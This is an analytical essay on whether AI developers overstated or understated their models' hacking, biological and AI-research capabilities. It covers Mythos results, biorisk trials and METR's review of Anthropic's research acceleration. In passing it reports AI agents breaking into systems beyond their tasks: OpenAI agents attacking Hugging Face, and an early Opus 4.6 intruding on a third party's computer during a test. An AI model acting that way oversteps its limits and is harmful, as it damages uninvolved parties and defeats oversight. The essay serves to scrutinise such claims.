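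Some public descriptions went much further. Thomas Friedman wrote in The New York Times that a widely available Mythos would let any criminal hack any major infrastructure system, which nothing in these results supports. In June, Senator Mark Warner said a general had told him that the model broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that this was an internal test and that the National Security Agency has not said what it found. The journalist who quoted Warner in The Economist later regretted leaving out the caveats. People on social media then described the test as a confirmed breach. Anthropic was responsible for the original alarm, but not for these accounts.

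### The comparison with GPT-2

Sceptics often compare Mythos Preview with GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in February 2019 because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI published a small version first and larger ones over the following months. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Outsiders could measure the skill that Anthropic warned about, and their measurements supported the warning on exploits. OpenAI's warning was about what people might do with fluent text, which no test could have settled in advance. Neither company could show how much harm an ordinary release would have caused. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* points out that Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model that it did not also sell.

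In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that history had repeated itself, and that two months after the panic Anthropic had added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who would pay. But the guardrails on that product, Claude Fable 5, pass hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, so the public did not get the ability that had caused the panic. Anthropic also described the unrestricted successor, Mythos 5, as "only modestly above" Mythos Preview on these tests, which a company trying to exaggerate each new model would be unlikely to write.

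### Did developers also understate hacking ability?

Outsiders have scrutinized reassuring statements about hacking less than alarming ones. In March 2026, a month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In the company's tests, the model's success rate at building exploits independently was near zero. This held up well in ExploitGym, where Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of 898 flaws as intended. But the model completed half the steps of the UK institute's simulated attack on average, so a reader who saw only the near-zero figure could have underestimated its ability to carry out attacks.

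Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, and Meta reported the same score for Muse Spark. Irregular designed the test and told Epoch AI that different developers' scores on it were comparable, which makes these results more convincing than scores on a company's private test. They support the conclusion that the models could not yet carry out complete attacks, but they don't show how close the models came, because only finished attacks count toward the score.

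Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model has the same independent chance of succeeding at each:

chance of a complete attack = (chance of success at each step)³²

| Success at each step | Complete attacks |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would have about a 70% chance of completing no attacks in ten attempts. A slightly better successor could complete half of its attacks, which would look like a sudden leap. These figures are only illustrative because real steps vary in difficulty, but they show how a developer can truthfully report a score of zero shortly before its models become dangerous.

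OpenAI's reassurances from 2025, which relied on its models' results in hacking contests, look weaker in hindsight. From mid-2025, AISLE was using models from several developers to find real flaws in important software, including 15 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Curl's maintainers confirm that AISLE's system and two others, one of them from OpenAI, found genuine vulnerabilities in curl, probably a dozen or more. These results suggest that the contests didn't measure some of what models could do as part of a good system. They don't show that OpenAI reached the wrong conclusion, because finding flaws in source code is very different from breaking into a defended network.

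On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra. That would be an understatement only if OpenAI already had evidence that settled the question. To judge that, an outsider would need to know which test results arrived during the 25 days before the company declared that Astra had crossed the threshold. Epoch AI's index doesn't help because it dates from June, too early to include Astra.

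The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a harsher test than any of these simulations because the target was a real company. But it is still reasonably consistent with "cannot rule out", because an attack on one company doesn't by itself establish the new route to severe harm that the Critical level requires.

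## Biological risk decisions and the randomised trial

Developers can't test biological danger as directly as the UK institute tested hacking, so they judge it from written questions, expert opinion and harmless laboratory exercises. Since 2025 they have often taken precautions because of this evidence without claiming that it proves their models are dangerous, which makes it harder to say afterwards whether they exaggerated the danger.

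### From "on the cusp" to "cannot rule out"

In spring 2025, OpenAI placed o3 just below its High level for biology and wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of reaching it. It expected later models to reach that level soon and said it was preparing safeguards.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of filters on dangerous requests and security against theft of the model's weights. It did so because its tests could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help, according to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It released Sonnet 4 at the same time without the package.

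In July, OpenAI also took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use software for its user, as High in biology. Google DeepMind and xAI had issued similar assessments by the end of the summer, so all four companies had changed position within about three months.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI found no strong evidence in the developers' tests that a model could enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, partly because the tests left out physical obstacles. Epoch AI still considered Anthropic "largely justified" in adding the ASL-3 protections, since the tests made the danger plausible.

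### How a sensible precaution can look like exaggeration

A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a danger is describing the evidence it has. It overstates the danger only if that evidence did rule it out, so a later discovery that the model was harmless doesn't make the statement false. Saying that a model *is* dangerous is a stronger claim, which later evidence can refute.

Suppose adding safeguards to a model means a loss of 1 unit, while releasing a dangerous model without them means a loss of 20. Safeguards are then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. If ten models each have a 20% chance of being dangerous, protecting all of them loses 10 units, whereas protecting none loses 40 on average. About eight of the ten will turn out to be harmless, so a critic counting afterwards would say the developer was wrong about those eight, even though a 20% risk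 justified protecting every model.

A fairer test would compare the probabilities that developers assigned with how often the danger proved real. But developers rarely say how likely they think it is that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that gives no probability also risks very little by saying it "cannot rule out" that possibility. A developer with poor tests could say this about almost any capable model and still benefit from making the model seem powerful.

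### The trial

The best evidence on how much mid-2025 models could help a novice in a laboratory came in February 2026. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together represented making a virus from a known genetic sequence but involved no dangerous pathogens. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions.

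| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main measure, set in advance) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis wasn't in the original plan and was added after they saw how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

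The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so active safeguards don't explain the weak effect. Participants could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks or so, and Opus 4.1 only for the last few days.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, paid for part of the trial, and employees of several developers helped design it. It is unclear which result would have suited the developers. A finding that AI helped participants would have justified their precautions, while a null result could have helped them argue for cheaper safeguards. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the staff who assessed the work didn't know which participants had used AI.

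### Why the trial doesn't settle the dispute

The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but fewer than 7% of each group did. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

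A reader might initially think it equally likely that AI has no effect and that it doubles the odds. A non-significant result has about a 95% chance if there is no effect and a 64% chance if the odds double. Knowing only that the result was not significant, the reader should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%. If the reader were instead comparing no effect with a tripling, the same result should lower the probability of a tripling from 50% to about 22%. The trial is therefore weak evidence against moderate help, though it is better evidence against very large help.

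A more precise estimate might not have settled the matter either, because Anthropic's policy doesn't say whether 1.4 times as much success would count as the significant help required by CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each stage of a project would also be a mistake. Doing so for three tasks gives 2.9, but the researchers estimated 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

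The conditions also differed from a real attempt. Participants couldn't study outside the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so more skilled users might have got more help. But participants who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. The laboratory was already equipped, and nobody had to obtain restricted materials or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

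The trial also can't test the line Anthropic drew between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, because participants in the AI group could use both.

The trial does cast doubt on using written tests to predict how much a novice would gain from AI. Models had beaten experts on such tests, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, against 12% of the internet group. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA design task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A developer that had inferred from test scores that its model could turn novices into capable laboratory workers would probably have overstated what the model could do, but the precautionary verdicts were weaker claims than that.

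### Other trials, including the developers' own

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a computer-based study from the same month, found a much larger effect. It compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

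The figures of 4.16 and 1.42 aren't directly comparable, because one measures accuracy on a problem and the other success in a laboratory. But the contrast suggests that AI helped novices more with knowledge and planning than with physical work. The smaller benefit in physical work would matter less to a group that already had someone with laboratory skills.

In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants also reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. This figure is self-reported, and filters may properly allow many questions that have peaceful uses. Still, it is a reason to be cautious when a developer says that safeguards make a capable model safe.

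Developers had run their own trials. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a January 2024 study in which 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on written tasks using either the internet alone or both the internet and GPT-4. The gains from GPT-4 were mild and not statistically significant.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported that a small laboratory study found no evidence of uplift. All participants did surprisingly well, including those with only internet access, so the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The larger trial's tasks were too hard. Anthropic published the small study's result less than four months after taking precautions over Opus 4, while also co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum. A company that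 only wanted its model to look dangerous would have had good reason not to publish that result or sponsor another study.

### Past one threshold and short of the next

By June 2026, Anthropic was treating the CB-1 threshold as crossed by default. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that the company would need compelling evidence to conclude otherwise, and that it may analyse a threshold in less detail once it has the safeguards to keep the risk low. This saves effort, but readers can learn less from later CB-1 verdicts about what a model can do.

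The decision on CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, was harder. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of it, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In the same summary, it wrote that without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Substantial evidence supported a higher verdict. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists had relevant specialist knowledge, but all of their teams did worse than two of the other three. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Several experts who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5 said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

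The exercise is not conclusive. Every team had the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The graders estimated the figure for working days rather than measuring it.

Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 mainly because it rarely had original ideas and showed poor strategic judgement. The model sometimes went ahead with plans after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also argued that AI tends to be less useful in real work than in tests, and that getting the best from it takes expertise. It acknowledged that it couldn't check whether the model's biological designs would work.

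These reasons fit the wording of the threshold, which a model crosses if it can replace a world-leading specialist. A model could greatly help an expert team without doing that. But Anthropic had revised the wording only the month before. Mowshowitz complains that the newer version covers only the replacement of scarce expertise, not other ways a model could help, and he accuses the company of moving the goalposts. Anthropic's own statement suggests that Mythos 5 would have crossed a threshold that required only significant help to well-resourced teams.

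Uncertainty therefore counted towards crossing CB-1 but was not enough for Anthropic to conclude that the model had crossed CB-2. The verdict looks lenient, but Anthropic disclosed the evidence against it and did not act as if the danger were small. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, warned of a substantial risk that such models would help malicious actors. The company offered the public only Fable 5, the same underlying model with new filters on advanced biology, and let only vetted users have the unfiltered abilities. It admitted that the new filters sometimes blocked harmless requests.

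*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a successor model, also concludes that the model probably didn't reach CB-2. But it notes that Anthropic's decision may have depended on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. It also estimates that human competitors in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. The reviewers, who used public evidence, criticised Anthropic for not getting a third party to check the verdict.

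The company's "low" rating for the risk from novel weapons, which it kept in August 2026, is hard to check for a different reason. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic gave each potential attacker a 1–10% chance of trying to develop such a weapon, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and a finished weapon a 5–20% chance of use per decade:

lowest: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000

highest: 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1 in 500

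With ten potential attackers, the range is roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Mowshowitz thinks even the top of the range is too low. A 1 in 50 chance of something much worse than Covid-19 would justify expensive precautions, so "low" doesn't necessarily mean negligible.

### Did the verdicts wait for the safeguards?

The dates fit the prediction that developers say a model has crossed a threshold once safeguards become easy to put in place, but the safeguards weren't always as ready as they seemed.

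| Date | Developer and model | Verdict | Safeguards at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI, o3 | Just below High | In preparation |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Opus 4 | Could not rule out dangerous help | ASL-3 in force at release |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Treated as High | Filters, with published evidence that they were fairly robust; few details on security |
| Summer 2025 | Google DeepMind | Possibly dangerous | Filters, with almost no public detail |
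| Summer 2025 | xAI | Possibly dangerous | Filters claimed, but the model still answered direct requests about a nerve agent |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos 5 | CB-1 assumed, CB-2 not crossed | Wider biology filters on Fable 5; no reliable protection against theft by states |

Shortly before it had to meet its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude many insiders with access to the systems that process model weights, perhaps because it couldn't meet the earlier version. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's bioweapon filters were also missing from some contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system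 from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but it still raised its February risk rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low". The earlier rating had understated the risk because the company overestimated its safeguards, even though it had already assumed that the model was dangerous.

Verdicts and safeguards would coincide even if every verdict were honest, because company policies require protections before release and companies usually announce verdicts at release. OpenAI had also said in advance that it expected to cross the threshold and was preparing for it. The models were improving at the same time, and several companies could have reached a similar level of ability within months of each other. Or Anthropic's announcement may have made it easier for rivals to follow, since their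 customers would face similar restrictions elsewhere.

Anthropic's treatment of Sonnet 4 counts somewhat against the cynical explanation. The safeguards were ready, so the company could have covered both models and appeared more cautious. But filters cost money to run and sometimes annoy customers, which gave it a reason to leave them off the cheaper model. xAI's case is also ambiguous. The company might have reported its model's abilities honestly before it had good protections, or found the admission easy because its safeguards cost so little.

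CB-2 is a better test because Anthropic has published its reasons for placing Mythos 5 below the threshold. If Anthropic places a later model above it soon after completing stronger protections, outsiders can check whether that model's original thinking and strategic judgement are better than Mythos 5's.

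## AI research speed and METR's inside review

Claims about AI-driven research are especially hard to check. Outsiders can test a model on a simulated network or give it to novices in a laboratory, but they can't see how fast a developer's own research is moving, because the evidence is in unreleased models, training records and the experience of staff.

The speed of AI research matters because of a possible feedback loop. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of part of the system card for Mythos Preview, describes the concern that AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds up development again and causes rapid, destabilising gains. One part of Anthropic's AI research threshold is meant to catch early signs of this. The company crosses it when it makes two years of progress in one and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. METR calls this an early-warning threshold, since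 progress could double while people were still directing the research.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company was comparing its pace with how fast it would have worked without AI. It was less confident than before because its best tests of research skill had become too easy.

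According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

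Since 1.97 is below 2, Anthropic's public statement was true on that indicator. But nobody can measure research speed to within 2%, so the same evidence would have supported "slightly more than 2" almost as well. Someone who read only the public version could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3 or 1.5, and would not have known that Anthropic thought it might already be past 2.

In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz. The figure it published in August was an upper bound, and a true speed-up of 1.97 would fit both.

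This resembles the earlier worked example, in which a developer slightly past a threshold reports a figure just under it. But one case can't show that the cost of safeguards influenced the wording, and Anthropic had an honest reason to say "less than 2", since it believed its estimate was probably too high.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

Anthropic invited METR to examine its research speed from the inside. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the review between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training records, headcounts and data on employees' use of AI. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR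 did not ask to try the unreleased models.

METR published two documents on 5 November. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR thought that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reported. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low. If METR is right, the understatement did not hide a catastrophic risk in July, but it could still have delayed the precautions that Anthropic plans for companies past the threshold.

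The longer document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates the speed-up itself. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR's range of about 1.3 to 3 times reflects the team's judgement and is not a statistical interval.

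Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and most of its reasoning about how much of the speed-up came from AI. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

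McCandlish replied the same day in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood relative to its policy. He didn't respond to METR's finding that the August report had understated the acceleration.

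### What the benchmark scores show

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time and compared the slopes before and after October 2025. It dated each model from the day most employees could use it, so released and unreleased models fit on the same timeline.

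| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, including new unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, without those models | 1.7 |
| METR's range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Toby Ord, allowing for a one-off jump | 1.4 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tasks, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Even the narrower interval is too wide to show whether the pace of progress has doubled. Treated as a rough guide to probability, it implies about a 40% chance that the true multiple is above 2.

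In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says the strongest objection to the headline figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. The objection is that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the index used to rise by 14 points a year and then rose by 26.6 in one year, 1.9 times as much. If the larger run accounted for 7 of those points, the underlying rise was 19.6 points, or 1.4 times the old rate.

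Later models help distinguish a jump from a faster trend, because after a jump the scores should go back to rising at roughly the old rate. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Their scores made a lasting change look more plausible. METR also said it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it had seen Anthropic's compute figures, which Ord had not. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, added that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but just the part that Anthropic had left in. This may be true, but it means Ord can't test the rest of the case.

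Anthropic's earlier pace might also have been unusually slow, which would make its later pace look faster. That could explain why the multiple falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR thought Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than theirs. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

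*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models to its own index, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch AI's independent ones. A constant amount of tuning would raise every score without making the trend line steeper, so tuning could explain the acceleration only if Anthropic had done more of it after October 2025.

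The index may also measure the wrong things, since it covers tasks that are easy to grade and progress on messier work may have been slower. But benchmarks can miss progress too. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even while AI has been solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but called this substantially uncertain. Part of the evidence is that the speed-up seems to have started around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried many more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's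 staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

New methods can speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated relative to a steady trend since 2023. This was apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR likewise thought that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

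Total speed-up and the part due to AI are therefore different quantities. Suppose a company's rate of progress rises from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 60% of the rise. AI's share alone would have taken the rate only to 1.6:

rate with AI's contribution alone = 1 + AI's share × (total rate − 1)

| Total rate | If AI caused 60% of the rise | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.54 | 1.72 |
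| 2.0 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| 3.0 | 2.20 | 2.60 |

METR's central estimates are a total rate of 2 and an AI share of 80%, which imply a rate of 1.8 from AI alone. For AI alone to double the pace at the same share, the total rate would have to reach 2.25, which is well within the range METR considered possible.

Comparing the company's pace with what it would have been without AI gives even lower figures. In the 60% example, other causes alone would have raised the rate to 1.4, so AI makes research about 1.4 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.4). With a share of 80%, the result is about 1.7. Benzinga's account suggests that Anthropic was making this comparison in August. If so, "not yet by a factor of 2" could have been correct even if total progress had already doubled.

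This narrows the disagreement between Anthropic and METR but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and 60% or 80% is surely substantial. The policy also counts a doubling that the company expects, and Anthropic had some reason to expect one, since its central estimate was just below two and it was already training stronger models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold.

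The choice of baseline could also hide some of AI's effect. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers may already have been getting some help from AI. If that help had made them 10% faster, a 1.9-fold speedup since then would put the company at about 2.1 times its pace before AI assistance.

### Late evidence and honest error

METR's October estimate is not a fair standard for judging Anthropic's August statement. The risk report covered events up to 15 July, and METR published 113 days after that date. At twice its earlier pace, a company would make progress in that time that used to take more than seven months. Two of the three new unreleased models finished training in August or later, so Anthropic couldn't have used their final scores in its report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's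 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR had included data from newer models.

The 1.97 figure is a fairer test because METR derived it from numbers Anthropic already had in August. It supports a charge of mild understatement, because Anthropic presented an uncertain estimate to the public as firmer and more reassuring than it was.

Many experts had also expected slower progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Greenblatt has since said he was seriously wrong. If people who study the question full-time could be this mistaken, Anthropic could have been mistaken without intending to mislead.

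But Greenblatt didn't have Anthropic's internal data, and METR's team saw it only after the review began. Honest error could explain a low estimate, but not why Anthropic privately acknowledged that the acceleration might have exceeded a factor of 2 while giving the public a more definite answer. Anthropic may have been protecting commercial secrets, as it later did with METR's evidence, or someone may have oversimplified the text. Either way, the public version would have understated the acceleration.

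Anthropic's decision to invite METR is evidence that it was not deliberately hiding the speed of its AI research. McCandlish says the company began the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic also let METR publish the finding that Anthropic's risk report was too reassuring. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold. The timing suggests that METR's review influenced that decision, although Anthropic was also doing its own analysis.

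### METR's review of the February report

Anthropic argued in its previous risk report, from February 2026, that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR agreed with this conclusion in its May review, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 helped persuade it, as did the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

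Anthropic based much of its case on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and that the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which probably made the model look slightly less capable. METR then wrote an updated version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

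METR's most important criticism in May was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the research itself. That is close to what METR concluded was happening by October, when AI was mostly assisting researchers and could not yet make the most important contributions on its own. METR had also recommended that Anthropic report indicators that give earlier warning of AI progress. By August, Anthropic's private report included at least one such indicator, which METR used to calculate the 1.97.

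In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk but criticised how the company had supported or described it. The errors METR identified lean towards understatement, but two reviews of one company are too few to establish a reporting bias, and a missing survey answer is minor.

### Bigger numbers for staff productivity

Anthropic has published much larger productivity figures for its staff. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Tom's Hardware noted that the figures were unaudited and came out days after Anthropic had filed to go public. A large number would have appealed to investors at that point, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's October prospectus presented AI that helps to build better AI as the core of its business plan. But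 Anthropic also warned that eight times as much code was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) assumed that the extra code was as good, line for line, as the old code. He found that, under every standard economic model he tried, coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed. If AI writes wordier code, or code that people need less, the estimate is too high.

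Anthropic made a bolder claim about Mythos. Its staff had reported becoming about four times as productive, and the company said this matched its own experience of the model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up to have every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

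By October, staff were reporting in informal emoji polls on Slack that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

METR had reason to be sceptical of estimates of how much AI helps. In its survey on AI-assisted work, METR (2026) found that respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it studied. METR suspected this was because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them. An early look at respondents' public work also suggested that the highest estimates were inflated.

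However, a 12-fold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. Part of the time needed to improve a model goes on waiting for training runs and experiments, which faster staff can't shorten. If a share *s* of the process becomes 12 times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/12)

The result is 2 when *s* is about 55%. Even if that part of the work took no time, the overall speed-up would be only 2.2. So the poll results don't show that Anthropic understated its research speed in August, and METR's estimate doesn't show that the staff were wrong about their work. Anthropic would be overstating its progress only if it presented the 12-fold figure as the company's pace, and METR's account of the polls doesn't suggest that it did.

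OpenAI's claims about automated research are harder to judge. The company says it has an "automated research intern", and The Indian Express quotes it as saying it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028. An "intern" could be anything from a tool that runs experiments to a system that chooses them, so the label gives little indication of how much faster OpenAI's research has become. METR's study covered only Anthropic, and without similar access to OpenAI's records, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's description is too generous or too modest.

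## How far to discount a developer's claim

Readers usually see a developer's claim before anyone outside the company has tested it. Newport ended his article on Claude Mythos Preview by recommending that readers "almost entirely discount" what AI companies say until someone can independently verify it.

He didn't follow the rule himself. Much of his evidence that the model was only an incremental improvement, including both benchmark scores, came from Anthropic. If he had ignored the company's claims, his case against it would have been much weaker.

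At the other extreme, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, took Anthropic's word for everything it had said about the model's hacking ability. The company had published examples and large technology firms were cooperating with it, so he thought a false claim "would quickly and obviously backfire". Outside tests later supported the claims about building exploits but didn't show a similar leap in finding flaws. Fear of a backlash also does little to keep a developer honest about what its model can't do, because those claims are harder to check.

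### Admissions, and facts that only the company has

A reader who discounts everything a developer says will also discount statements that hurt the developer. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its bioweapon filters had not covered some contractors for eleven months. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but according to The Next Web, Anthropic admitted that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less skilled attackers that its policy is meant to stop. The same fault had switched off the logging, so it is hard to see how an outsider could have discovered any of this without Anthropic's disclosure.

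The same is true of a hacking incident from January 2026, which predates the three Anthropic had already disclosed. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's computer during a test, apparently mistaking the machine for part of the exercise. Anthropic told the victim and signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents.

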